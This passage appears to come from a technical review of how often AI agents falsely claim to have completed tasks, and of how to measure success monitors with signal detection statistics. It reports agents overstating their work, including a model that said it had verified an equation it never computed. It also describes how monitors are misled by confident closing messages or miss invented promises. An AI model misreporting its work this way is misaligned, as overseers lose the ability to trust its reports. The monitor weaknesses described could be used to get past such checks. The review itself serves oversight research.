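The 34.7% is hard to use as a base rate for other reasons. It counts sessions, and a long session gives an agent many chances to oversell its work. One misleading statement about a side issue is enough for a session to count, even if the agent corrects it later. The same judge and rubric gave a rate one-sixth as high on Transluce's sessions, so the rate must depend heavily on the users, tasks and models. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 produced most of the SWE-chat sessions, and newer models may behave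 differently.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) drew sessions at random from SWE-chat, took one work report from each and compared its claims with the record of what the agent had done. One author labelled the reports and another verified the labels. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) had at least one false or unsupported claim.

This is close to Zhang's 34.7%, but the agreement is partly coincidental. A session often has several reports, so under the same standard the rate per session should be higher than the rate per report. Yang and colleagues seem to have applied a stricter standard or found more of the cases. Their rate also depends on the unit, since the precision and recall they give for their detector imply that only about a fifth of the individual claims were unfaithful.

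Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents retracted after a user challenged them. Many of these were not false completions. While 69% overstated what the work had achieved, others were wrong about a detail. For example, one agent correctly added four items to a to-do list but reported that the list had grown from 6 to 14. If the task was to add the items, a success monitor that flagged this report would be raising a false alarm.

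SWE-chat has gaps of its own. Its developers chose to share their logs, and abandoned sessions may leave none, so failures could be underrepresented.

### What developers report about their own models

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, mostly give changes from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote new final replies in past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, and a model labeled the results. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 did in the same simulation. The rates are per conversation turn, and most turns probably contain no completion claim, so the result can't be turned into a base rate.

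OpenAI says overclaiming success on coding tasks is usually of low severity. It also gives a more serious example, in which GPT-5.6 Sol updated a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when it knew it hadn't. The script assigned the expected answer instead of computing it.

Anthropic tested whether its models would honestly summarize a coding session in which tests failed and features were missing. Digital Applied (2026), quoting the system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that 65.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries were dishonest, compared with 4.6% of Fable 5's. Yet in OverclaimBench, Fable 5 explicitly claimed a full review in 74% of its incomplete runs. Both figures are shares of failures, so the denominator doesn't explain the gap. One possible reason is that failing tests are plainly visible in a session, whereas an agent that skipped 59 files has to keep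 track of what it didn't read. Whatever the reason, a low rate of false claims about one kind of failure doesn't imply a low rate for another.

Cheating rates, such as those in the tracker that the security company Gray Swan began publishing in December 2026, don't measure how often agents falsely claim completion. An agent that cheats and says so has made no false claim, and an agent can make a false completion claim without cheating, for example after misreading an error message. Broad counts of misbehaviour don't measure false claims either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks produced about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol had received, but false reports are only one of the behaviours that could lead to such a flag.

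### Measuring the base rate of a deployed agent

The rates above range from 0.4% to 78% of completion claims, so an operator can't safely assume that any of them applies to their own agent. For a better estimate, the operator can list every completion claim the agent made in a set period, with one closing report per task, then draw a random sample and label each claim in it against the final state of the environment. The share of claims that a monitor flags is not a reliable estimate of the base rate. In the earlier example, the monitor flagged 14.9% of claims when only 7% were false, and correcting the flagged share requires the monitor's error rates.

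Reports in which the agent admits failure can be left out when checking for false claims of completion. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 such reports, though, up to about 13% of these admissions could be wrong.

The estimate needs an interval. If p is the share of sampled claims that are false and n is the sample size, the 95% Wilson interval, which Smyth and colleagues also use, is

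(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The Wilson interval works better for rare events than the usual "plus or minus two standard errors", which would give an interval of zero width if the sample had no false completions. With none in 100 claims, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 3.7%. The table shows how the interval narrows as the sample grows, at a rate of 7%.

| Claims labelled | False completions found | 95% interval |
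|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 3.4% to 13.7% |
| 400 | 28 | 4.9% to 9.9% |

These intervals assume that the claims are independent, which is doubtful when many come from the same user or task. In the SWE-chat data, one user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion, the other behaviour Zhang measured. If a sample has m claims from each user and the correlation between a user's claims is ρ, the variance of the estimated rate is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten claims per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and 400 labels give about as much precision as 210 independent ones. Taking one or two claims from each of many users avoids most of this loss of precision. If the operator draws users or sessions first, as Yang and colleagues did with sessions, each claim should also be weighted by the number of claims it represents, so that users with many claims don't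 count for too little.

Dividing the claims into strata by task type shows where the false completions are and keeps a change in the mix of tasks from being mistaken for a change in the agent's behavior. Telecom makes up 41% of the completion claims in Advani's data. If its share rose to 80% and airline and retail split the rest equally, the overall base rate would fall from 7.0% to 2.6% even though the agents behaved as before. The overall estimate is the sum of Wₕpₕ, where Wₕ is a stratum's share of all claims and pₕ is the share of its sampled claims that are false.

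Stratifying can also reduce the number of labels needed. For a fixed number of labels, the overall estimate is most precise when each stratum's sample is proportional to Wₕ√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), using rough rates from a pilot sample. For Advani's three domains, this divides 400 labels into about 106 for airline, 245 for retail and 49 for telecom. This allocation needs about 30% fewer labels than a simple random sample to reach the same precision. But 49 telecom claims would most likely contain no false completions, so an operator who needs a separate figure for telecom has to label many more.

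The operator should repeat the estimate whenever the model, the instructions or the tools change. In Smyth and colleagues' delegation experiment, the base rate fell from 52% to 31% when one instruction changed. Smaller changes are harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 7% to 14%, an operator needs about 300 labelled claims from each version of the agent. Detecting a fall from 7% to 3.5% with the same probability takes about 630 from each.

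## Separating how well a monitor discriminates from how readily it flags

A tester can calculate a monitor's discriminability (d′) and criterion (c) from its hit rate and false alarm rate.

### Deriving d′ and c

The standard model assumes that suspicion scores are normally distributed for both true and false completions, with the same spread but a higher mean for false ones. The units of the score are arbitrary, so we can set the mean for true completions to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. The mean for false completions is then d′. The monitor flags every claim that scores above a threshold k.

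The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve: z(p) is the point with a share p of the distribution below it. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Its inverse, Φ, turns a position back into a share. A true completion scores above k with probability Φ(−k), and a false one with probability Φ(d′ − k), so

z(false alarm rate) = −k and z(hit rate) = d′ − k.

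Subtracting the first from the second removes the threshold:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate).

The criterion c is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two means, which is at d′/2:

c = k − d′/2 = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)].

The monitor in the earlier example caught 80% of false completions and flagged 10% of true ones. Its d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and its c is −½(0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22. A positive c means the threshold is above the midpoint, so the miss rate (here 20%) is higher than the false alarm rate (here 10%). A negative c means the reverse. A monitor that flags claims at random has a d′ of zero, no matter what share it flags.

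In papers that count success as the positive class, d′ is the same but c has the opposite sign. Some authors, including Landy, use c for the quantity called k here. Subtracting d′/2 from their c gives the c used here.

### The ROC curve, AUROC and Youden's J

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. Suppose a monitor rates 100 false completions and 100 true ones from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most suspect. Of the false completions, 40 get a 5, 25 get a 4, 15 get a 3, 12 get a 2 and 8 get a 1. The corresponding counts for the true completions are 5, 10, 15, 25 and 45. Each threshold on the rating scale gives one point on the curve.

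| Flag if the rating is | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| 4 or more | 0.65 | 0.15 | 1.42 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 or more | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.37 | −0.16 | 0.50 |
| 2 or more | 0.92 | 0.55 | 1.28 | −0.77 | 0.37 |

The hit rate more than doubles from the top of the table to the bottom, but d′ hardly changes because the monitor's ratings are the same throughout. Only the cut-off changes, and c measures its position. If we plot the z-transformed hit rate against the z-transformed false-alarm rate, the equal-variance model predicts a straight line with a slope of one, and these four points come close to that.

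AUROC is the area under the curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen false completion looks more suspect than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting as half. Under the model, the difference between two such scores has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2).

A d′ of zero gives an area of 0.5, and a d′ of 1.4 gives 0.84. Joining the example's points with straight lines gives 0.82, a little less because the lines lie below the smooth curve.

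Youden's J, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, is the height of a monitor's operating point above the ROC diagonal, where random flagging falls. Under the model, J is highest for a given d′ when c = 0, where it equals 2Φ(d′/2) − 1. J therefore depends on the threshold as well as on discrimination, so a monitor with a better ROC curve than another can have a lower J at its current threshold. Whether c = 0 is a sensible threshold depends on the base rate and on how harmful misses and false alarms are.

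### A new model behind the same monitor

Rosset and colleagues tested whether their Universal Verifier was better than two older monitors only because it ran on a newer model. They moved both older monitors to GPT-5.2 and left the prompts unchanged. The table shows their results on the 140 internal runs, recalculated with failed runs as the signal.

| Monitor (model) | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | J | d′ (95% interval) | c (95% interval) |
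|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 1.2 (0.8 to 1.7) | −0.17 (−0.39 to 0.06) |
| WebJudge (GPT-5.2) | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.3 (0.7 to 1.9) | −0.83 (−1.10 to −0.55) |
| WebVoyager (GPT-4o) | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.8 (0.4 to 1.3) | 0.29 (0.07 to 0.51) |
| WebVoyager (GPT-5.2) | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 1.4 (0.9 to 1.9) | −0.57 (−0.82 to −0.31) |
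| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 2.8 (1.8 to 3.8) | −0.93 (−1.43 to −0.43) |

WebJudge's accuracy and J both fell with the newer model, but its d′ barely changed. The large change was in c, as it flagged far more of both the failed and the successful runs. If the signal detection model holds, moving WebJudge's threshold back to the midpoint would give a hit rate of 74% and a false alarm rate of 26%, slightly better than the o4-mini version could achieve. WebVoyager also became much more ready to flag, but its d′ rose too, from about 0.8 to 1.4.

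In Rosset and colleagues' second dataset, the same swap instead raised WebJudge's accuracy, from 0.64 to 0.74. A tester who looked only at accuracy would have adopted the new model on this dataset and rejected it on the other. WebJudge again flagged more readily, with c falling from about 0.46 to −0.05. This raised its accuracy, even though d′ fell from 1.4 to 1.2, because about five in six of the runs had failed.

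The intervals are wide because the internal set is small. The published rates fit a split of 59 failed and 81 successful runs. For hit rate H, false alarm rate F, n₁ signal cases and n₀ others, the standard error of d′ is approximately

√[H(1 − H)/(n₁φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F)/(n₀φ(z(F))²)],

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The standard error of c is half as large. If WebJudge's two sets of verdicts were independent, the 95% interval for its change in d′ would run from −0.6 to 0.8, and for its change in c from −1.0 to −0.3. So the monitor almost certainly became readier to flag, but its discrimination could have improved or deteriorated by a meaningful amount. Even WebVoyager's gain in d′ has an interval that just includes zero.

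Both versions judged the same runs, so a paired analysis would probably narrow these intervals. The tester can repeatedly resample the runs, keeping each run's two verdicts together, and recalculate the difference each time. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, used this method to compare two generations of DeepSeek models. The criterion moved by 0.27, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.41, while d′ rose only from 1.27 to 1.32.

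When false completions are rare, their number limits how precisely d′ can be estimated. In the example with 1,000 claims, the 70 false ones contribute about nine-tenths of the variance of d′, so adding more true completions would hardly narrow the interval around 2.12, which runs from about 1.8 to 2.5.

The Universal Verifier's d′ of 2.8 warrants more caution than its interval suggests, because its designer tuned it over 32 experiments and measured its agreement with human labels on this same internal set. On the second dataset, its rates give a d′ of about 1.3 against the annotators' first, blind labels and about 2.1 against the labels they revised after reading the verifier's reasoning.

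### When the criterion moves and accuracy misleads

Accuracy can also stay almost constant while a monitor becomes much worse at catching errors. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images, with and without an explanation attached. When a plain explanation was attached, the models rejected fewer wrong answers (30%, down from 42%) but also fewer correct ones (13%, down from 23%). Average accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. With wrong answers as the signal, c rose by 0.39 on average, and d′ showed no clear change.

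In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a shift in the opposite direction. Five models checked restaurant recommendations that came with increasingly detailed accounts of how an assistant had verified them. As the accounts became more detailed, the pooled false alarm rate rose from 39% to 60% and accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70. The hit rate stayed at 99–100% and d′ stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7, so Chen and colleagues attribute the whole drop in accuracy to the criterion.

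The rise in false alarms is clear, but the evidence that d′ stayed the same is weaker. With the most detailed accounts, the models missed none of about 285 bad recommendations. Two misses would have lowered the calculated d′ from about 2.7 to 2.1. The task was also too easy to test discrimination well, because the review that exposed the error was always on screen.

A similar caution applies to most reports that "only the criterion moved". Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, put a completed check and repair of one mathematical solution into a model's context before asking it to check another. The criterion, c, moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations of model and wording, and in 13 of them the change was significant after correction for multiple tests. No change in d′ was significant after correction, but they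 point out that their test for d′ was only half as sensitive, because its standard error is twice that of c.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied how models decide whether to act. On a test of when to call a tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64) but need opposite corrections. Gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

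The criterion c is hard to compare across benchmarks because it is measured from the midpoint between the score distributions for true and false completions, which depends on the examples. Suppose a monitor's threshold gives a false alarm rate of 20%. Its c is −0.16 on a test with obvious false completions (d′ = 2) but 0.34 on a test with subtle ones (d′ = 1), even though the threshold is the same. If both tests contain the same kind of true completions, it is better to compare false alarm rates.

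To get a fixed scale, Dong and colleagues wrote 1,880 questions in which a rule calculates how much an action helps. For instance, a humidifier helps a very dry room and harms a very wet one. They estimated a model's criterion from the point on this scale at which it says "yes" half the time. Most models were biased against acting, and by reversing the question, the researchers found that in a few this was largely a bias towards the word "no". The same check would be useful for success monitors, because a judge that favours "no" will flag too much when asked "Is the task done?" and too little when asked "Is anything missing?"

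The researchers then changed the criterion directly by adding a fixed direction to a model's internal activations. Training the model to imitate this altered version of itself made the shift permanent without significantly changing discrimination. Training on correct answers raised discrimination but also moved the criterion. It therefore seems possible to adjust how readily a model says "yes" without making it better or worse at the task, though the researchers did not apply the method to a monitor of agents.

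### Comparing each fault with its own clean run

A monitor can have a positive d′ without being able to tell true completions from false ones if the two come from different kinds of task. Mohammadi (2026) demonstrates this in *trajectory-judge* with a simulated customer-support desk. A script handles every case correctly, and a program then inserts a single fault into a copy of a correct run. The test has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six fault types.

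Four of the fault types, covering 200 runs, leave the agent's final reply unchanged. In 75 of these runs, the agent refunds the wrong amount but the reply states the right one, so the reply is false. In the other 125, the customer gets the correct outcome but the agent breaks a step of the procedure. A judge that reads only the request and the reply can't detect any of these faults. Yet a 14-billion-parameter model given only those two texts flagged 34% to 76% of the runs, depending on the fault type.

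Those figures reflect how often the judge flagged clean runs of the same kind. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, 10 of 17 clean refunds with a restocking fee and 10 of 16 clean cases in which the order had already been refunded. It flagged none of the other 50 clean runs. Fault types that can occur only when a refund is due had the highest hit rates because the judge flagged many refunds even when they were clean.

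Mohammadi addresses this by comparing each faulty run with the clean run it came from. The measure, paired discrimination, is the share of faulty runs that the judge flags minus the share of their clean originals that it flags. It resembles Youden's J, except that the false alarm rate comes from the same mix of tasks as the hit rate. Paired discrimination was exactly zero for the four fault types that leave the reply unchanged.

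Ordinary d′ doesn't remove the problem. The judge flagged 33 of the 100 clean runs and 109 of the 200 faults it had no way of detecting, which gives a d′ of about 0.55. When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the hit rates on these fault types fell to 20–26% and paired discrimination stayed at zero.

The same model did far better when it saw every step and had instructions to check each one. It flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs, although with 100 runs the false alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. But it was poor at spotting invented promises in the reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. It caught one of the four invented sentences all 8 times, but the other three only once in 42 attempts. A single d′ for the whole test would hide this weakness, which is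 serious for a monitor meant to catch false claims.

Inserted faults are also more clear-cut than real ones. When the same 14-billion-parameter model acted as the agent, a rule-based checker found faults in 13 of 60 runs, all cases of stopping too early. The step-by-step judge caught 6 of these in a rerun, but it had caught 44 of 50 inserted early stops. Real trajectories have no matching fault-free version, but the tester can at least compare false and true completions of the same task, or calculate both rates separately for each task type.

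### Extreme rates and unequal variances

The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. In one of Rosset and colleagues' experiments, the Universal Verifier flagged all 59 failed runs and 28% of successful ones. A common correction, which Landy attributes to Hautus (1995), adds half a case to each cell of the two-by-two table. It changes the hit rate from 59/59 to 59.5/60 and gives a d′ of about 3.0. With ten times as many runs and the same perfect hit rate, the corrected d′ would be about 3.7. The corrected d′ therefore depends on the number of runs as well as on the monitor, so the raw counts should accompany it.

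The assumption of equal variances can also fail. False completions might include both blatant failures and nearly perfect ones, which would spread their scores more widely than those of true completions. The line of z-transformed points then has a slope s other than one, equal to the standard deviation of the true completions divided by that of the false ones. Its equation is z(hit rate) = a + s·z(false alarm rate), so the usual formula gives

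d′ = a + (s − 1)·z(false alarm rate).

Now d′ changes whenever the threshold moves, even if the two distributions stay where they are. When the slope is known, a better measure is

dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s·z(false alarm rate)],

which equals d′ when s is one.

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, measured such slopes for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions in 168,000 trials, and each answer's score was the average log-probability that the model assigned to its words. With correct answers as the signal, the slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.87, so the scores of correct answers varied more than those of wrong ones. With errors as the signal, the slopes would be about 1.15 to 1.9.

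A slope in that range would change the comparison of WebJudge's two models. With a slope of 1.5, the rise in WebJudge's false alarm rate from 33% to 57% would by itself add 0.3 to the calculated d′. The observed increase was only 0.1, so the underlying discrimination would have fallen. Almost half of WebVoyager's apparent gain would also disappear. Nobody knows whether these monitors have such a slope, because a single yes-or-no verdict on each run gives only one point on the curve, and a line of any slope can pass through one point.

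Cacioli also tested whether temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, works as a threshold. Raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 moved the criterion but also increased AUROC by 0.07 to 0.15. One model's accuracy fell from 59% to 34% even as its AUROC rose. Temperature changed which answers the models gave and how widely their log-probabilities spread. The effect may be smaller for a monitor, which judges runs that already exist, but a new temperature could still change d′.

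### Getting a whole curve from a monitor

The simplest way to get more points is to ask for a rating instead of a verdict. A five-level scale gives four cut-offs, as in the example above. Because both rates contain sampling error, Landy recommends fitting the curve by maximum likelihood rather than ordinary regression.

Stated confidence works the same way if the monitor uses enough of the scale, but some monitors don't. Chen and colleagues found that qwen3-next-80b reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a correct recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. Another model, gemma-3-27b, averaged 91.3 when it was right and 75.6 when it was wrong, which leaves a larger gap in which to set a threshold.

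A tester can also run the monitor several times on each claim and use the share of "flag" verdicts as the score. Eight runs allow eight cut-offs, from "flag if any run flags" to "flag only if all do". Mazaheri and Mazaheri took eight samples per item because a single fixed verdict can't reveal a change that makes every item slightly more likely to be flagged but changes few verdicts.

Running a judge several times on the same trajectory helps only if its verdicts vary. Mohammadi ran the step-by-step judge three times on each trajectory, and a majority vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises. Flagging whenever at least one run did raised the hit rate on invented promises from 16% to 36% and the overall false alarm rate from 1% to 2%. No vote threshold could catch the other 32 invented promises, because none of the three runs had flagged them.

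If the provider reveals token probabilities, the probability of the verdict "not completed" gives a finer score from a single run. Cacioli, for example, plotted curves from log-probabilities sorted into 20 bins. Such curves depend on the chosen score, however. A model can assign high probability to an answer because the wording is fluent, and Cacioli found that the models' own wrong answers often scored as high as correct answers written by someone else.

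Asking the monitor to be stricter or more lenient is a less dependable way to trace the curve. Cacioli's *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found that, across 13 models, the type of system prompt affected both the criterion (c) and discrimination (d′), but had a much larger effect on the criterion. When Cacioli told models to be conservative, however, the criterion hardly moved and discrimination fell. Points from different prompts may therefore lie on different curves.

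Once the tester has several points, a z-transformed plot shows whether they lie near a straight line with a slope of one. If they do, d′ is a fair summary. If not, AUROC can still be interpreted as a probability, since it doesn't assume normal distributions. But it averages over the whole curve, including false alarm rates that no operator would accept, so two monitors with the same AUROC can have very different hit rates at a false alarm rate of 5%.

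## Choosing what evidence the monitor sees

Moving a monitor's threshold can't raise its d′, but giving it better evidence can. Some false completions look exactly like true ones in the material that the monitor reads. Suppose a share u of them do. At best, the monitor catches all the others and flags these at its false alarm rate F, so

hit rate ≤ 1 − u(1 − F) and AUROC ≤ 1 − u/2.

If 30% of false completions leave no trace in the transcript and the false alarm rate is 10%, the monitor's hit rate can't exceed 73% and its AUROC can't exceed 0.85, however capable the model is. For the same reason, Mohammadi's judge, which read only the request and the reply, could not detect faults that left the reply unchanged. A monitor has more evidence if it also reads the full transcript, looks at screenshots, or inspects the environment.

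### Closing messages and transcripts

Advani gave five language models about 95 false completions and 105 successful runs from τ²-bench and asked whether the agent had completed the task. Each model judged the runs under five prompts, and three also judged them with the benchmark's task specification, which lists the expected actions. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

| Judge | Full transcript | Closing message removed | Checklist | Agent's text removed | Turn by turn | With task specification |
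|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.54 | – |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.51 | – |

With this many runs, any score between about 0.42 and 0.58 is compatible with guessing. Only four of the 28 scores lie outside that range, and all four came from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best, 0.64, corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5. Advani also reworded the question, and one version warned that agents sometimes falsely claim completion, but no result exceeded 0.65.

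Missing evidence is unlikely to fully explain an AUROC of 0.64. If a judge used its evidence perfectly, that score would mean that 72% of false completions looked the same as true ones. Yet the transcripts include the agent's tool calls and their results, and the task specification told the judge which calls to expect. Advani concludes that the judges had the information and failed to use it. However, the study cut tool arguments to 200 characters and tool results to 300 when preparing text for its classifiers. If the judges read the same shortened text, they may not have seen some of the evidence.

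Advani attributes this to judges anchoring on confident closing language. Three of the judges gave suspicion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher to runs that ended in the language of failure than to runs that ended in the language of completion. That gap is weak evidence by itself, because an admission of failure is a good reason to think a run failed, so even a perfect judge would show a gap. In a more direct test on runs where the agent had admitted failure, only the closing message was rewritten, as a confident claim. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs.

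The closing message influences judges, but removing it raised AUROC by at most 0.08 and slightly lowered AUROC for DeepSeek-R1. The judges must also have had trouble reading the rest of the transcript.

Much simpler monitors scored higher on the same benchmark. Advani trained classifiers on counts of words and word pairs, with extra weight on the rarer ones. On tasks that didn't appear in the training data, these classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.4. A fine-tuned neural network with 184 million parameters reached 0.83. On agents that didn't appear in the training data, the word-count classifiers reached 0.90 to 0.91.

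These scores probably overstate how well the classifiers would work as success monitors. Advani identified false completions by phrases in the closing message, but counted every run that reached the goal state as successful, whatever the agent said at the end. A classifier can therefore score well by detecting completion claims, even if it can't distinguish true claims from false ones. The classifier's most important features do include "successfully" and "to a human". Detecting completion claims would not help a monitor that judges only runs where the agent claims completion.

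The mix of domains helps the classifiers too. Telecom accounts for 44% of the successful runs but only 2% of the false completions. On the full set of runs, a program that only recognised telecom conversations would have an AUROC of 0.71.

Advani checked whether the classifier relied only on the phrases used for labelling. Removing its 30 most important features lowered AUROC by only 0.001, and a classifier trained without the closing message scored 0.92 instead of 0.93. The signal is spread over many words, but those words can still reveal the domain and the type of request.

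When classifiers trained on airline runs judged retail runs, or the reverse, their AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Two likely reasons are the change in vocabulary and the loss of the telecom shortcut. Adding 100 labelled false completions and 100 admitted failures from the new domain brought the simplest classifier back to 0.83. But at retail's base rate of 12%, a reviewer would have to label about 840 randomly chosen claims to find 100 false completions.

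Advani's AppWorld test compared false completions with admitted failures and included no successful runs, so it doesn't measure how well a monitor judges completion. A classifier that read the agent's sequence of API calls reached an AUROC of 0.95 on unseen tasks, while the best language-model judge reached 0.54. But agents in AppWorld write "success" or "fail" themselves, so separating the two groups doesn't require a classifier. Because both groups failed, a perfect judge of completion would give them the same score and have an AUROC of 0.5.

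A text classifier seems most useful for finding the kinds of runs that often go wrong, but it can't establish whether a particular refund exists. Advani found that the classifier's scores were only moderately correlated with the best judge's (0.41), and that a weighted average of the two raised AUROC from 0.83 to 0.86.

### Screenshots

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published a benchmark of phone agents in which they tested six judge designs, each with five models, on 931 labelled runs. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. Their own simple design puts the request, the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots into a single prompt. They also ran it with only the last screenshot, which shows what the earlier ones add. The rates below are calculated from their precision and recall.

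| Model | Screenshots | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Last only | 0.86 | 0.18 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | Up to 48 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Last only | 0.83 | 0.12 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Up to 48 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 2.8 |

The extra screenshots removed most of the false alarms but hardly changed the hit rate. This makes sense if agents often finish a task and then move to another screen, leaving the proof of success in the middle of the run. Wang and colleagues found that relying too much on the last screenshot was the most common cause of GPT-5-mini's persistent errors. Catching many of the failures the judge still missed probably requires closer reading or evidence that no screenshot contains.

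These judges look far better than Advani's, but newer models can't be the only reason, because both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. It judged 78% to 87% of the phone runs correctly, depending on the design, but its AUROC on the customer-service runs never exceeded 0.64. The phone benchmark includes all kinds of failure, while Advani's comparison includes only failures that the agent presented as successes. The studies also labeled runs differently. Advani's labels came from a check of the database, while Wang and colleagues' annotators worked from the same screenshots and actions as the judges, so a change that silently failed to save could fool both annotators and judges.

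Rosset and colleagues designed their Universal Verifier to look through every screenshot of a web agent's run without putting them all into one prompt. It works in six main steps:

1. The verifier writes a rubric from the request alone, before it sees the run. In an early version, a single model call wrote and scored the rubric, and the model chose criteria that it knew the agent could meet.
2. A model rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion. The ratings form a matrix with a row for each screenshot and a column for each criterion. When an agent had to find a recommended face wash and buy it on Amazon, screenshots of the magazine article scored high for identifying the product and later ones for the purchase.
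3. For each criterion, the verifier selects the most relevant screenshots and extracts what they show.
4. It scores the rubric first from the agent's actions and text, and then again with the screenshots, which take precedence over the agent's claims. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%. The abstract on its own screen gave 2.8%.
5. It looks for side effects that the user didn't ask for, such as an extra item in the shopping cart.
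6. It gives separate verdicts on the process and the outcome. An agent that meets a login wall and reports it can get full marks for process, but the outcome is still a failure.

A success monitor needs the outcome verdict. It also has to check whether the agent claimed completion, because otherwise it would count an agent's honest report that a login wall blocked it as a false completion.

The rubric needs as much care as the screenshots. A successful run scored 5 out of 9 on one early rubric because the rubric required ticket prices and links that the user hadn't requested. The same run scored 5 out of 6 on the revised rubric. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics accounted for about half of the verifier's improvement in agreement with human labels.

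Comparing monitors that use the same model helps separate the effect of their design from that of the model. On the 140 internal runs, the Universal Verifier with GPT-4o caught 64% of failed runs and flagged 12% of successful ones, for a d′ of about 1.5. WebVoyager's evaluator had a d′ of about 0.8 with the same model. With o4-mini, the Universal Verifier caught 85% and flagged 25%, for a d′ of about 1.7, compared with 1.2 for WebJudge. The monitors also see different evidence. The Universal Verifier gets both the agent's action history and its final answer. WebVoyager's evaluator doesn't get the action history, and WebJudge doesn't get the final answer, so it can't check what the agent told the user.

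Wang and colleagues found less benefit from elaborate designs. They ran WebJudge with GPT-5-mini on their phone benchmark, and it was 87.6% accurate, compared with 90.8% for their simple judge. The published figures imply that WebJudge caught about 92% of failed runs and flagged 16% of successful ones, while the simple judge caught 86% and flagged 5%. WebJudge flagged runs more readily but was worse at distinguishing failed runs from successful ones (d′ of 2.4, compared with 2.7).

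The two studies don't directly contradict each other, since Wang and colleagues didn't test the Universal Verifier. But the verifier's results on the internal runs are probably better than they would otherwise be, because the labels followed the same guidelines as its prompts and its designer tuned it on those runs. The agent also matters, because Rosset and colleagues' runs came from Fara-7B, a small model that often invented details in its answers, which makes checking its claims against screenshots especially useful.

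The choice of model can also affect which errors a judge makes. Wang and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of five judge designs got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of 48 such runs were false alarms. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were misses, often because the judge overlooked a condition such as "nearest" or accepted a partly finished task.

### Letting the monitor inspect the environment

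A screenshot can show edited text without showing whether the agent saved it. Sun and colleagues' VeriCUA, published in October 2026, can check the file. After the agent's run ends, it first identifies the apps, folders and databases in the environment. Then it writes a rubric of requirements and chooses checks for each one, such as reading a file, querying a database or taking a new screenshot. It uses each result to help decide what to inspect next. Its access is read-only, so it doesn't change the state it is checking.

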